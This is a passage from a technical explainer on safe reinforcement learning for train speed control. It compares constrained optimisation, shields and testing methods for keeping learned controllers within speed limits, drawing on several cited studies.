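A hundred trips would meet this budget if each had one second of overspeed, or if 99 had none and one had 100 seconds. At 20 m/s, a train travels two kilometres in 100 seconds, four times the length of the restriction in the example.

The reward can even favour the second pattern. A train that brakes late enough to spend one second over the limit on every trip saves 0.39 seconds per trip. A train that holds 20 m/s through the stretch on one trip in 25 has the same average overspeed but saves an average of 0.71 seconds per trip. If some trains leave late and others leave on time, the best policy will use most of the allowance on the late ones, because they gain the most from it.

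In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) found this kind of behaviour when training a program to balance a double pendulum. Two constrained methods learned policies that prioritised the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The average cost stayed within the budget but varied widely between runs.

### Zero budgets, chance constraints and limits at every step

A designer who wants a stronger promise has to write a different constraint.

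| Constraint | What it promises | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Average overspeed of at most 1 s per trip | A low average over many trips | 100 s on one trip in 100 |
| Average overspeed of zero | No overspeed, except with probability zero | Overspeed in conditions outside the average |
| Chance constraint: overspeed on at most 1% of trips | At least 99% of trips expected to be clean | Any amount of overspeed on the remaining 1% |
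| Average of at most 1 s over the worst 1% of trips | A bound on how bad the worst trips are on average | More than 1 s on some of those trips |
| Limit at every step | No overspeed at any moment, from any starting state covered | Overspeed from starting states not covered |

With a budget of zero average overspeed, good trips can't offset bad ones, because overspeed can't be negative. But the multiplier can then never fall. If exploration noise keeps pushing the train slightly over the limit, the multiplier rises for as long as training continues, and the controller becomes steadily more cautious.

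A zero budget also rules out a useful theoretical guarantee. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that a learner can avoid violations throughout training, with probability as close to one as desired, if it starts with a known policy whose cost is strictly below the budget. Crawling is such a policy for a train with any positive budget, but no policy qualifies when the budget is zero, because cost can't be negative. Even when the guarantee applies, individual trips can still break the limit, because the theorem defines a violation as an expected cost above the budget.

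Chance constraints need no new algorithm. The designer assigns a value of 1 to each trip with any overspeed and 0 to every other trip, so the expected value is the probability of a violation. But this measure, like Zhou's pass-or-fail safety index, doesn't reflect how serious a violation is. Conditional value at risk, the average over the worst trips, does. Limiting it would rule out the record of 99 clean trips and one with 100 seconds of overspeed, because the worst 1 per cent averages 100 seconds.

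Constraints at every step need a more complex method, because each possible state of the train has its own constraint and a single multiplier gives them all the same weight. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) say in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that this usually makes a policy too cautious in safe states and leaves it unsafe in dangerous ones. They use a neural network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state. This could help on a railway, because a low speed limit needs a larger penalty rate than a high one.

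The paper's constraint also looks ahead, as the braking curve does, because a state counts as feasible only if no violation follows from it under the current policy. The paper proves that the multipliers converge if the network can represent them exactly and if reward and safety depend on the policy in a mathematically convenient way. The experiments use a tolerance of 0.1 instead of the zero limit, to keep the policies from becoming overcautious.

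Sootla and colleagues instead include the controller's remaining allowance in the state. Once a run uses up its allowance, a large penalty replaces the normal reward. The state would then show whether the train had any of its one second left, and the constraint would apply to each trip separately. With an infinite penalty, any policy that has a finite expected return satisfies the constraint with probability one. In practice the penalty must be finite, and very large values produced some extra outliers. For a limit with no allowance, the method amounts to a heavy penalty for the first violation.

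The table shows results for a robot arm that had to reach a target while limiting its time near an unsafe region, with a cost budget of 10. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) limits each change to the policy so that the policy's predicted cost stays within the budget.

| Method | Average cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 18.15 | 19.14 | 19.36 |
| CPO | 9.95 | 11.69 | 13.18 |
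| Lagrangian | 6.44 | 12.44 | 14.85 |
| Lagrangian on the worst 1% of runs | 7.81 | 13.90 | 17.41 |
| Remaining allowance in the state | 4.51 | 8.78 | 9.12 |

All the constrained methods met the budget on average, but only the last also met it at the 99th percentile. The Lagrangian methods had not converged on this task, so their figures may overstate the problem. The method aimed at the worst runs did no better here than the ordinary one, which shows that a stricter constraint is not enough if the algorithm can't enforce it.

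### Why trained controllers still break the limit

The multiplier responds to violations that have already happened. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard multiplier update to an integral controller, which acts on accumulated error. The update responds slowly when the policy changes and then overshoots, so training swings between too much speeding and too much caution.

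One remedy, from *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), is to make the multiplier also depend on the current violation and how fast it is changing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues add an estimate of the disturbances that make the cost fluctuate, and start with a loose budget that they gradually tighten. They report up to 74 per cent fewer violations than existing methods, though some remain.

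A controller that learns in a simulator only has to obey the speed limit by the end of training, but the algorithm must estimate whether it does from a sample of trips. Suppose a controller overspeeds for 100 seconds on one trip in 100, and each update uses 20 trips. About 82 per cent of the samples contain no violation, and each of those lowers the multiplier. A sample with one bad trip gives an average of 5 seconds of overspeeding per trip, five times the true average.

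A controller can also stay within an average overspeed budget while ignoring a rare restriction. If one training run in 100 contains the example restriction, a controller that ignores it every time has an average overspeed of 0.25 seconds, well within a one-second budget. The designer can prevent this by giving runs with restrictions their own budget and multiplier.

Meeting the budget in training does not guarantee that a controller will obey a restriction unlike any it saw there. A controller that receives the limits ahead as input may well brake for a new one, but the constraint applied only to the training distribution. In principle, a controller could adapt after training. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that does this by adjusting the multiplier from one episode to the next. On average it peaked within three episodes in navigation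 and speed-limit tasks, and around the tenth in a simpler grid task. A train that adapted this way could break a new limit on several trips before it learned to obey.

That method also caps the multiplier at the largest tested value that keeps the average return above 75 per cent of the return without a penalty. The cap protects performance, but if enforcing the speed limit requires a larger multiplier than the cap allows, the constraint becomes an ordinary penalty that other rewards can outweigh.

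### Results from trains and benchmarks

No train study seems to have used CPO, a Lagrangian method or a Lyapunov method (which keeps a bound on expected future cost within the budget) to enforce speed limits and reported how often the controller broke them. The closest study, *Tracking interval control for urban rail trains based on safe reinforcement learning* (Lin, Qiu and Li, 2024), uses a constrained Markov decision process to control the distance between two trains, with a Lagrangian method that adds a quadratic penalty. In simulation, this method improved the study's safety measure by 30 per cent over an ordinary Lagrangian method and by 60 per cent over a fixed multiplier. These percentages do not show how often trains came too close.

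*A Learning-Based Approach for Train Timetable Rescheduling With Robustness Guarantee* (2025) applies a Lagrangian method to timetables rather than to driving. Zhao and the Sophia University researchers used shields instead of a Lagrangian method to enforce speed limits.

The best available evidence therefore comes from simulated robots, some of which have to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) set a limit of 1.5 for three walking robots. With two Lagrangian methods, three of the six average final speeds were over the limit, at 1.52, 1.63 and 1.67. The highest is 11 per cent over, or 13.9 m/s in the example restriction. The averages were between 1.32 and 1.44 with CPO, and between 1.30 and 1.48 with the paper's own method, which uses a multiplier for each state. Since these are averages, a robot with an average below 1.5 may still have exceeded the limit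 at times.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of setting the multiplier. For the fixed multiplier, they tried 25 values on each task and used the best one for each budget. The table shows how many of four navigation tasks ended with an average cost over budget, based on ten training runs each.

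| Multiplier | Over budget, budget of 10 | Over budget, budget of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the best value found | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Standard update | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Update with proportional and integral terms | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Most of the excesses were small. The standard update had three, all below 27. The third method had the largest, ending one task at 27.5 with a budget of 10. It also earned more than three times the standard update's reward on that task, so anyone comparing the two on reward alone would have preferred the controller that broke its constraint.

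Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update method is consistently best, and that the ranking depends on both the budget and the task. *GUARD* (2023), a broader benchmark, found that Lagrangian methods were the safest overall, while CPO tended to keep its reward high but sacrifice safety, particularly on complex robots. This conflicts with CPO's good results on the speed-limited robots, so a designer would have to test both CPO and Lagrangian methods on the train.

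Learners that predict the effects of their actions may break speed limits less often during training. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that its learner broke a running robot's speed limit in fewer than two of 100 training episodes, while the methods it was compared with broke the limit much more often. Train dynamics are well understood, so a similar approach seems promising for railways.

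### When the timetable cannot be kept legally

If the speed limit is a constraint and punctuality is part of the reward, a train that can't make up lost time within the limit arrives late. It can always obey the limit by going slower, as long as it starts below its braking curve.

Making punctuality a constraint too can create a problem with no solution. Suppose the train may arrive at most three seconds late and may not overspeed at all, but obeying the speed restriction makes it 17.8 seconds late. When the controller breaks one constraint, that constraint's multiplier rises until the controller breaks the other instead. With equal step sizes, both multipliers grow indefinitely, and the controller speeds in about 28 per cent of updates. If the punctuality multiplier's step size is ten times as large, the controller speeds in about 69 per cent. The step sizes therefore affect how often the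 controller speeds during training, and the controller that enters service depends on when training stops.

The designer has to decide in advance which goal takes priority when the speed limit and the timetable conflict, and it should be the speed limit. Before the run, the control system can calculate the shortest legal running time and compare it with the time available. If the train can't meet the schedule legally, traffic controllers need to know, because a late train can delay others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Integration of Train Trajectory Optimization and Timetable Rescheduling* treats driving and rescheduling as one problem, on the grounds that the usual division between them makes communication inefficient.

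Ranking the goals is one way to put the limit first. The controller minimises overspeed, then lateness among the runs with the least overspeed, then energy use among those that are equally punctual. Weighting the goals can give the same result in ordinary conditions. With penalties of 72 points per second of overspeed and 100 per second of lateness, the example train obeys the restriction. But if the operator raises the lateness penalty to 150 points per second, perhaps because the train might miss its slot at a junction, speeding removes 2,670 points of lateness penalty and adds only 1,800 for overspeed, so the train speeds. Under a ranking, the train would obey the restriction however high the lateness penalty was.

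When control is imprecise, a train aiming for 10 m/s is slightly less likely to drift over a 12.5 m/s limit than one aiming for 12 m/s, so a strict ranking puts the slower train first however late it is. The designer therefore needs a tolerance below which differences in overspeed don't count. It is safer to apply this tolerance to a limit set below the posted one, so that small errors don't take the train over the posted limit.

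Sometimes the train cannot avoid breaking the limit, as when a signaller imposes the example restriction with the train only 50 m away. The train will then enter the restriction too fast even under full braking. Under the ranking, the controller should still brake fully and accept the delay. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, 2023) studies learning without the usual assumption that a safe action is always available, and proves that total violations need grow no faster than the square root of the number of steps.

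## Overriding unsafe commands while the train runs

Penalties and constraints shape what a controller learns, so the protection they give depends on how well the training worked. A shield works while the train is running. It predicts the effect of each command and replaces any that would be unsafe. Even with a badly trained controller, the train can then stay within the speed limit, although it may run late or give an uncomfortable ride.

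The hand-written rules in Zhou and colleagues' study were a shield of this kind. According to the overview *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, researchers first combined shields with reinforcement learning in 2018, initially in computer games, and have only recently applied them to robots and road vehicles.

### How a shield checks a command

Suppose the example train's controller issues one command per second. The train is 150 m from the restricted stretch, running at 20 m/s, and the controller commands it to hold that speed.

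1. The shield predicts that in one second the train will be 130 m from the stretch, still at 20 m/s.
2. It calculates the bound at that point. The braking curve allows 20.4 m/s there.
3. The predicted speed is below the bound, so the shield passes the command.

A second later, the same command fails the check because it would leave the train moving faster than 19.4 m/s, the most the braking curve allows 110 m from the stretch. The shield could order full braking, which would slow the train to 12.5 m/s about 8 m before the stretch. It could also brake at only 0.6 m/s² for this second and fully after that, which would slow the train to 12.5 m/s just as it reaches the stretch.

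The check has to use the braking curve, because a shield that looked only at the posted limit would act too late.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a general way to find the bound when no formula is available. An algorithm starts with the set of states that break the rule. It then adds every state from which no choice of commands is guaranteed to keep the train out of the set, and repeats this until there are no more to add. For a train with reliable brakes, the result is the region above the braking curve. The shield passes a command only if that command keeps the train out of this region.

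When the train is below the curve, the shield does not change the controller's commands. If the train is already above the curve, no command is safe, so the shield applies full braking.

### Restricting, replacing and clipping

A designer can step in before the controller chooses a command, after it chooses, or after the simulated train has moved.

| Design | Effect on the example train | Possible on a real train? |
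|---|---|---|
| Restrict the choices beforehand | From 130 m away, the controller can choose only commands that brake hard enough | Yes |
| Replace unsafe commands afterwards | The controller can command full traction, but the train brakes | Yes |
| Clip the speed in the simulator | The train holds 20 m/s up to the stretch and enters it at 12.5 m/s | No |

Restricting the choices is simple when there are only a few, such as the four driving modes. Some common learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. For other algorithms, it is usually easier to replace unsafe commands after the controller issues them, because the shield can then sit between any controller and the train. But replacement can slow exploration and make it harder to tell which command earned the reward.

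Clipping is the easiest of the three to program, but it works only in a simulator, because no brake can remove 7.5 m/s of speed instantly.

### What the guarantee covers

A shield's guarantee depends on how accurately it models the train. If the model leaves out gradients and braking delay, the shield can apply its rules correctly and still let the train exceed the speed limit on a downhill slope.

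This also limits what a simulated test can prove. If the shield and the simulator use the same equation of motion, the shield's predictions are exact, and a correctly programmed shield will prevent all overspeed in the simulation whatever the controller does. That result is a useful check on the programming, but it is very weak evidence about how the shield would perform on a real train with worn brakes.

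One remedy is to assume the worst plausible conditions, as train protection and Kabra and colleagues' verified controller do. These assumptions can't be too pessimistic, because a shield that allowed for brakes that never work could not let a train move at all. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore also describes shields that allow a small risk. They pass a command if the chance of a violation within a set number of steps stays below a threshold, assuming the safest possible driving after that command.

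In the overview's demonstration, a simulated drone had to deliver a package past buildings, with a 5 per cent chance at each step that the wind would push it off course. With a zero-risk shield, it learned to fly round the buildings. Shields that allowed a 3 or 5 per cent risk let it fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and scored higher with them than with a zero-risk shield or no shield.

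These shields do not account for risks already taken. Suppose a train's shield allows a 1 per cent risk of overspeed at each restriction. On a line with ten restrictions, a controller that always used the full allowance would have a 9.6 per cent chance of breaking at least one limit, if the risks were independent. The designer therefore has to set the threshold for each restriction based on the acceptable risk for the whole trip.

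The shield's bound should also be low enough that the shield acts before automatic train protection (ATP) does, or ATP's disruptive braking will still occur.

### S-PPO: choosing again after an unsafe choice

S-PPO is the 2024 design with the 300-point arrival bonus mentioned in the discussion of penalties. Designed for a 1,975 m section of Beijing's Yizhuang Line, it adds a safety check to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update.

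The controller chooses one of the four driving modes for each stretch of up to 30 m. If the chosen mode would take the train above the speed curve from ATP anywhere in that stretch, the program removes it, rescales the probabilities of the other modes so that they add up to one, and chooses again. Suppose the controller gives full traction a probability of 50 per cent, cruising 20, coasting 20 and braking 10, and the first two are unsafe. Coasting then has a probability of two-thirds and braking one-third. Removing the unsafe modes before the first choice would give the same probabilities.

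The baseline was ordinary PPO. Each time it made an unsafe choice, it lost one point and the simulator left the train where it was. Each version trained for 5,000 trips, and the experimenters averaged the counts over ten repetitions.

| Unsafe choices per practice trip | S-PPO | PPO with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5 | 44.18% of trips | 12.44% |
| More than 5, up to 10 | 51.96% | 44.96% |
| More than 10 | 3.86% | 42.60% |

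These figures count the unsafe actions that the controllers chose during training, not how often the finished train broke a limit. Neither version let an unsafe choice take effect. Part of the gap may also exist because ordinary PPO could repeat an unsafe choice from the same position, whereas S-PPO removed the choice after one attempt.

S-PPO's counts settled at a lower level after about 1,000 trips but did not reach zero. On more than half of all practice trips, its controller made more than five unsafe choices, so the check was still overriding some of its commands.

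The check did not make the trains late. With three rewards, S-PPO's trips took within 0.21 seconds of the planned 130 seconds, compared with 0.57 seconds for ordinary PPO. S-PPO also used 2 to 5 per cent less energy. On four other speed-limit layouts, S-PPO stayed within 0.2 seconds of the planned time.

### SSA-DRL on Chengdu's Line 17

Zhao, Xun and colleagues go further with their shielded controller, SSA-DRL, which they aim to train to work without corrections. They published the design in a journal as *Autonomous Operations With a Safe Reinforcement Learning Approach for Urban Rail Transit* (2025), but the figures below come from Zhao's earlier preprint.

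The shield enforces rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always be true and what must happen next. In Zhao's example, the limit is 120 km/h and the rules keep the train between 1 and 119 km/h. They also require it to coast between accelerating and braking. If a train at 20 m/s coasted for one second before braking, the shield would have to act 20 m earlier.

When the shield rejects a command, the program simulates each safe alternative a few steps ahead. It uses the network's proposals for the later steps, discards any sequence that becomes unsafe, and picks the alternative with the highest expected reward. Most calculations took less than 0.02 seconds, well within the usual control cycle, which Zhao gives as 0.2 seconds.

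SSA-DRL also has a second network, which learns to imitate the complete runs with the highest rewards, including the corrections made in them. This network can become the final controller.

Zhao tested the design in simulation on eight sections in both directions, for sixteen runs in all. One version used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), and the other used soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards the learner for keeping its choices varied. Neither version exceeded the speed limit with the shield active. The table shows five of the runs.

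| Run | Timetable | SAC, average time | DDPG, average time | SAC, interventions | DDPG, interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1, up | 86 s | 135.66 s | 106.17 s | 0 | 5.4 |
| Section 2, up | 183 s | 215.46 s | 228.30 s | 0.04 | 8.4 |
| Section 3, down | 259 s | 267.76 s | 293.65 s | 0.04 | 9.4 |
| Section 7, down | 138 s | 138.82 s | 134.46 s | 0.28 | 10.2 |
| Section 8, up | 172 s | 170.64 s | 180.07 s | 0.34 | 4.7 |

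Both versions were much less punctual than S-PPO, averaging about 14 seconds late across the sixteen runs. Five of the 32 average times fell outside the 30-second margin that Zhao allows, and only four were within the three seconds that Zhou and colleagues allow. The SAC version's times also varied widely on the first section, with a standard deviation of 58 seconds.

The simulated trains used less energy than the real ones on nearly every run, but this is weak evidence of a saving. Slower trains usually need less energy, and the simulated figures exclude the energy recovered in braking while the real ones include it.

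The second network did reduce the number of interventions. With the shield alone, the DDPG controller needed an average of 60.5 per run and the SAC controller 40.7. With SSA-DRL, the averages fell to 9.6 and 0.1. The improvement was uneven. On section 6 in the down direction, the DDPG figure barely changed, from 18.8 to 18.6. (Some of the percentages in the preprint do not match its counts. For example, it gives a fall from 31.9 to 6.6 interventions as 23 per cent, when it is 79 per cent.)

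The shield never intervened for the SAC version on the section 1 run where it averaged 50 seconds late. A low intervention count can come from skilful driving or from driving so slowly that the shield has nothing to correct, so the count is hard to interpret without the trip time.

### Full traction all the way

Zhao also tested whether a network trained on one section could drive on another. A network that fails in unfamiliar surroundings may issue the same extreme command at every step. The train never arrives if that command is full braking, but it may well complete the trip under full traction, because the shield brakes whenever necessary. To recognise this case, Zhao counted how often the shield intervened on a train given full traction at every step.

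Those counts are also a useful baseline for judging the DDPG controller that trained with only a shield. Zhao does not make this comparison, but the preprint contains both sets of counts.

| Run | Interventions, DDPG with shield only | Interventions, constant full traction |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5, up | 35 | 35 |
| Section 5, down | 34 | 34 |
| Section 6, up | 38 | 38 |
| Section 7, down | 66 | 66 |
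| Section 4, down | 39.8 | 40 |
| Section 3, up | 136 | 143 |
| Section 2, up | 58.4 | 163 |
| Section 1, down | 19 | 93 |

For fourteen runs, the preprint gives the number of times the shield corrected the learned controller and the number of times it corrected constant full traction. The two counts are within 10 per cent of each other in ten runs, including four where they are identical. The counts in those four runs are averages over many test trips, yet they are whole numbers, as would be expected if every trip went the same way.

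Most likely, the network had become stuck on full traction on these runs and the shield was mostly controlling the train. The counts can't prove this, because different commands could need the same number of corrections. Constant full traction was probably a failure to learn, not evidence that the controller had learned to speed for reward, because Zhao's reward penalises energy use and deviation from an average speed. On the other four runs, the learned controller needed far fewer corrections than full traction, so it had clearly learned something.

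A test that recorded only overspeed would have missed all of this, because a competent driver and a stuck network would both get perfect scores.

In the transfer test, Zhao took SSA-DRL networks trained on section 8 and ran them on the other seven. The SAC network, tested in the down direction, needed no interventions on any of the seven sections, but the train was often extremely late.

| Section, down | Timetable | SAC network from section 8 |
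|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 s | 97 s |
| 2 | 204 s | 391 s |
| 3 | 259 s | 500 s |
| 4 | 101 s | 139 s |
| 5 | 103 s | 134 s |
| 6 | 106 s | 117 s |
| 7 | 138 s | 293 s |

The DDPG network, tested in the up direction, needed between 18 and 56 interventions per run. On section 3 it took 1,147 seconds for a trip timetabled at 276 seconds.

Zhao counts a transfer as successful if the train completes the trip with far fewer interventions than under full traction. By that standard, the SAC network succeeded on two sections and the DDPG network on six. Zhao concedes that the experiment is not rigorous. Its main weakness is probably that the controller's input omits the speed limits, so a network moved to another section has no information about where to slow down. The SAC network's clean record is probably due more to slow running than to any knowledge of the new line.

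### When the simulator slows the train

In his master's thesis at Kaunas University of Technology in Lithuania, *Development of a Neural Network for Optimal Train Power Control*, Janickas (2026) clipped the speed in the simulator. The controller recommends engine power to the driver of a 1,750-tonne freight train on a route of about 180 km. It chooses among nine levels from 0 to 1,600 kW and has no brake action, partly because braking wastes energy on a freight train that can't recover it.

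If the chosen power would take the simulated train over the speed limit, the simulator sets the speed to the limit. Janickas expects the driver to keep the real train to the limit by slowing it manually.

The reward has no term for overspeed. Janickas relies on the energy term instead, since any extra power is wasted when the simulator holds the train at the limit. This discourages the controller from pushing against a constant limit. Where the limit drops, the energy term gives the controller some reason to coast beforehand, because the simulator removes speed that took energy to build up. But nothing requires the train to slow down enough before the lower limit begins.

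Clipping also makes the simulated trip faster than a real one could be. In this simulator, the train in the running example would hold 20 m/s right up to the restricted stretch. A driver braking at 1.0 m/s² would have to start braking 122 m before the stretch and lose 1.4 seconds on the approach. At 0.2 m/s², perhaps more realistic for a heavy freight train, the driver would need 609 m and lose seven seconds.

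Janickas's thesis considers three ways of handling a rule. Ending the run and applying a penalty both give the learner feedback about violations, but enforcing the rule in the simulator does not. The main danger of enforcement, as Janickas warns, is that the learner may ignore the rule entirely unless something else in the feedback discourages this, which would make the learner less useful in practice.

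Under this arrangement, the driver replaces the shield. The final controller's simulated trip lasted just over four hours, and throughout it the driver would have to notice every recommendation that was too fast and brake in time. Keeping to the speed limit would depend on human attention, as it did at Amagasaki.

Janickas's thesis describes an early controller as speeding through the first half of the route and then slowing down strategically. "Speeding" here means running ahead of schedule, since the simulator made it impossible to exceed the speed limit. The train slowed down because arriving more than 10 per cent early would have lost it the arrival bonus.

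One result in the thesis hints that more training can encourage risk. Extending training from 3,000 to 5,000 practice trips raised the best score from 1.485 to 1.506. Janickas observed that the resulting trip had more edge-case behaviour, which improved performance at the risk of violating requirements. The train still arrived within the allowed 15,000 seconds and used 4.7 per cent less energy than a train running at a constant 800 kW, which arrived 540 seconds late.

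### Why a controller may never learn to brake

A shield can prevent the experience that would teach a controller to brake. Suppose the example train is on its braking curve, where only full braking is safe. If the controller commands full traction, the shield replaces that command with full braking. The speed, position and reward are then the same as if the controller had commanded full braking itself, so the reward doesn't train it to choose the safe command.

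What the controller learns from an intervention depends on which command the program records. If the program stores the original command with the result of the replacement, full traction appears to be as good as the braking that replaced it. Zhao's pseudocode seems to do this for the main network, although this may only be a notation error. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to the replacement command instead. The controller then learns an accurate value for braking, but still has no data on what full traction would have done there. It has to estimate that from other places, where full traction may have worked well.

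Zhao cites two problems with shields from earlier research. The final policy can still include unsafe commands, so the shield has to stay active after training, and the controller never learns to avoid those commands by itself. Zhao considers both problems severe for trains, because a shield that constantly searches for safe commands could take longer than the control cycle allows.

There is a reasonable case for accepting the learner's dependence on the shield. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield with fixed rules is, from the learner's perspective, part of the environment, so a learning algorithm that would settle on a good policy without a shield will also do so with one. If the shield is reliable and always present, it need not matter which component orders the braking. Railways already rely on ATP in a similar way, although they expect it to intervene rarely.

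The case is weaker for a controller that needs correcting on most steps. The train may alternate between traction and sharp braking, which wastes energy and makes the ride uncomfortable. If the shield fails or its model is wrong, the controller adds no protection of its own, leaving only ATP. A controller that learned to rely on the shield's rules may also drive badly if engineers change them, for example after new brake tests.

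### Reducing the dependence

A designer can penalize the controller for interventions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a version of this in which the shield adds a negative reward for risky actions. The intervention penalty can be much smaller than an overspeed penalty, which has to outweigh the 18 seconds that the example train gains by ignoring the restriction, because the shield has already removed that gain. If the controller commands full traction throughout the slowdown and the restricted stretch, the shield intervenes about 48 times at one command per second. If the controller issued the shield's commands itself, the trip would be identical but incur no penalty. In principle, even an intervention penalty of a tenth of a point is enough to make that the better policy.

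Too large a penalty for each intervention makes the train slow, as a heavy overspeed penalty does. Suppose that when the train runs at the limit, imprecise control leads to an intervention every other second, or 20 over the whole stretch. Running 1 m/s slower avoids them all but takes 3.5 seconds longer. If the controller loses 100 points per second of lateness, it will run slower once the penalty exceeds about 17 points per intervention.

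Too small a penalty could also fail with a design like Zhao's, which searches for the best safe alternative only when the network outputs an unsafe command. A network that drives poorly might get more reward by outputting unsafe commands and letting the search replace them, unless the penalty is larger than the benefit. Making the penalty proportional to the size of the correction may also help, because the network would then get feedback on whether its commands are getting closer to safe ones.

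Learning from corrected runs, as SSA-DRL's second network does, avoids the need to choose a penalty. The network learns to issue the braking command that the train actually carried out. Zhao's counts are the best evidence that any of these remedies works on trains, since interventions fell in both versions. But the network learns only from situations that arose in its best runs, so it may respond poorly after an unusual delay, and it copies whatever was wrong with those runs. Zhao does not report trip times for the controllers with only a shield, so it is unclear whether the imitation contributed to SSA-DRL's delays.

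The third remedy is to start training with good examples. Lyu and Miyatake's controller, from Sophia University, first learns from optimised driving patterns and then practises on its own. Because the examples teach it roughly when to brake, it should need fewer corrections early in training. Its network also keeps information about previous states, which helps it allow for delays in traction and braking. A safety filter still overrides commands that would break a speed limit or leave too little room to brake, including in situations the controller has not learned to handle.

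In simulation, this controller learned faster and performed better than four standard algorithms, including DDPG, SAC and PPO. The university's announcement does not give the number of interventions, so it does not show whether the expert examples reduced dependence on the filter. It also does not separate the effects of the examples and the network's memory. Later practice could undo some of what the examples taught, because the shield would still correct a bad command without penalizing the controller.

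No train study seems to have compared the three remedies on the same controller. A small penalty for interventions is probably the best one to try first, because it is easy to add, combines easily with the other two, and applies in every situation the controller reaches during training, including those that no expert example covers. The best test would be to measure both interventions and trip times, with and without the penalty, on lines where the speed limits change.

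## Testing a controller and deciding whether it may run

Intervention counts and trip times show how much a controller depends on its shield, but not how close the train came to breaking a limit or how far over it the train would have gone without the shield. A tester therefore also has to record speeds and distances, over enough different runs for a result with no violations to be good evidence that the controller obeys speed limits.

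### What to measure

A controller that speeds can do well on both punctuality and energy use, so a test needs other measures. The table shows the pass-or-fail safety index from Zhou and colleagues and four other measurements for six runs of the example train. Only the third run uses a shield.

Spare braking distance here means the distance left to the restricted stretch minus the distance the train needs to slow to 12.5 m/s. The table gives its smallest value while the train is still going faster than that.

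| Run | Pass-or-fail score | Greatest excess speed | Distance above the limit | Spare braking distance | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts braking 202 m before the stretch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80 m | 0 |
| Starts braking 123 m before | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 m | 0 |
| Commands full traction throughout, with a shield | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 m | About 48 |
| Starts braking 202 m before, later drifts to 12.6 m/s for a second | 0 | 0.1 m/s | 13 m | 80 m | 0 |
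| Starts braking 102 m before | 0 | 1.5 m/s | 20 m | −20 m | 0 |
| Holds 20 m/s | 0 | 7.5 m/s | 500 m | −122 m | 0 |

The first three runs all get a perfect score. But the second has only a metre to spare, so almost any brake delay would put the train over the limit. In the third, the shield does all the braking. The last three runs all score 0, from the brief drift to the run in which the controller ignores the restriction completely.

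Averages can hide a single bad run, so a test report should also give the worst value of each measure.

The measurements have to cover the whole train. Suppose the example train is 120 m long and accelerates as soon as its front leaves the restricted stretch. Its rear car will still be in that stretch when the train reaches 19.9 m/s, almost as fast as if the controller had ignored the restriction. A log that compares the speed only with the limit at the front would show no overspeed.

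Infrequent sampling can also hide overspeed. The train that brakes 20 m too late is over the limit for only 1.5 seconds, so a log with one reading per second could show a maximum excess anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s.

With the shield switched off in the simulator, the program can still check every command and count those the shield would have replaced. This count and the number of interventions with the shield on are both worth reporting. They may be very different, because an uncorrected train soon reaches speeds that a shielded train never does.

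### Finding the cause of overspeed

A tester can switch off the shield and exploration noise in the simulator, then change one condition at a time. This usually shows whether overspeed comes from the reward, imprecise control or missing information about the limit.

Varying how late the train departs is probably the most informative test. Suppose the train can obey the restriction and arrive on time only if it leaves on time, because it can't make up a delay anywhere else. If the reward heavily penalises each second early or late but doesn't penalise overspeed, the best policy is to run through the stretch just fast enough to recover the delay. The train would run at about 13.9 m/s if it left 5 seconds late, 15.7 m/s for 10 seconds, 18.1 m/s for 15 seconds, and 20 m/s for 18 seconds or more. A controller whose speed rises with lateness in this way is almost certainly breaking the limit to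 keep to the timetable.

A result that shows no change is harder to interpret. A controller with a reward for short running times may speed whether or not the train is late. A controller like Zhou's can't respond to a late departure because it doesn't observe the time. In that case, the tester can train a second copy on a tighter timetable and compare the two.

The next test adds restrictions that were not in the training runs, with random positions, lengths and limits. Some limits should be lower than any used in training. Slowing from 20 m/s to 8 m/s takes 168 m, for example, so a controller that receives the limits for only the next 150 m can't slow the train in time for a new 8 m/s restriction, whatever its reward. The tester should try each restriction with punctual and late departures. If the controller brakes for a new restriction when the train is on time but not when it is late,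 it has the information it needs, and the reward is the likely cause of the speeding.

Varying the train's mass, the gradient and the brake delay shows how precisely the controller brakes. With a two-second brake delay, a controller that always starts braking 122 m before the stretch exceeds the limit for about the first 40 m. If the train is instead 20 per cent heavier and its brakes don't compensate, it exceeds the limit for about 24 m. A controller that holds 20 m/s for all 500 m has a different problem, because it doesn't slow down for the limit at all.

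Switching off the shield can mislead testers, because a controller trained behind one may speed even if the training reward doesn't favor speeding. Testers can check whether it does by comparing the training reward for the unshielded run with the reward for a run that obeys the limit.

It also helps to compare the number of interventions with the number under constant full traction, as with Zhao's networks. If the two are close, the tester should look at the learned controller's raw commands before considering the other causes.

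| Test | If the reward favours speeding | If control is imprecise | If the controller lacks the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later departure | Speed in the stretch usually rises | Small errors, perhaps more often | No response to the restriction at any lateness |
| New restriction | May brake when on time but not when late | Brakes in about the right place | Doesn't brake there, may brake where an old one was |
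| Longer brake delay | Still speeds through the stretch | More overspeed at the start of the stretch | Still speeds through the stretch |
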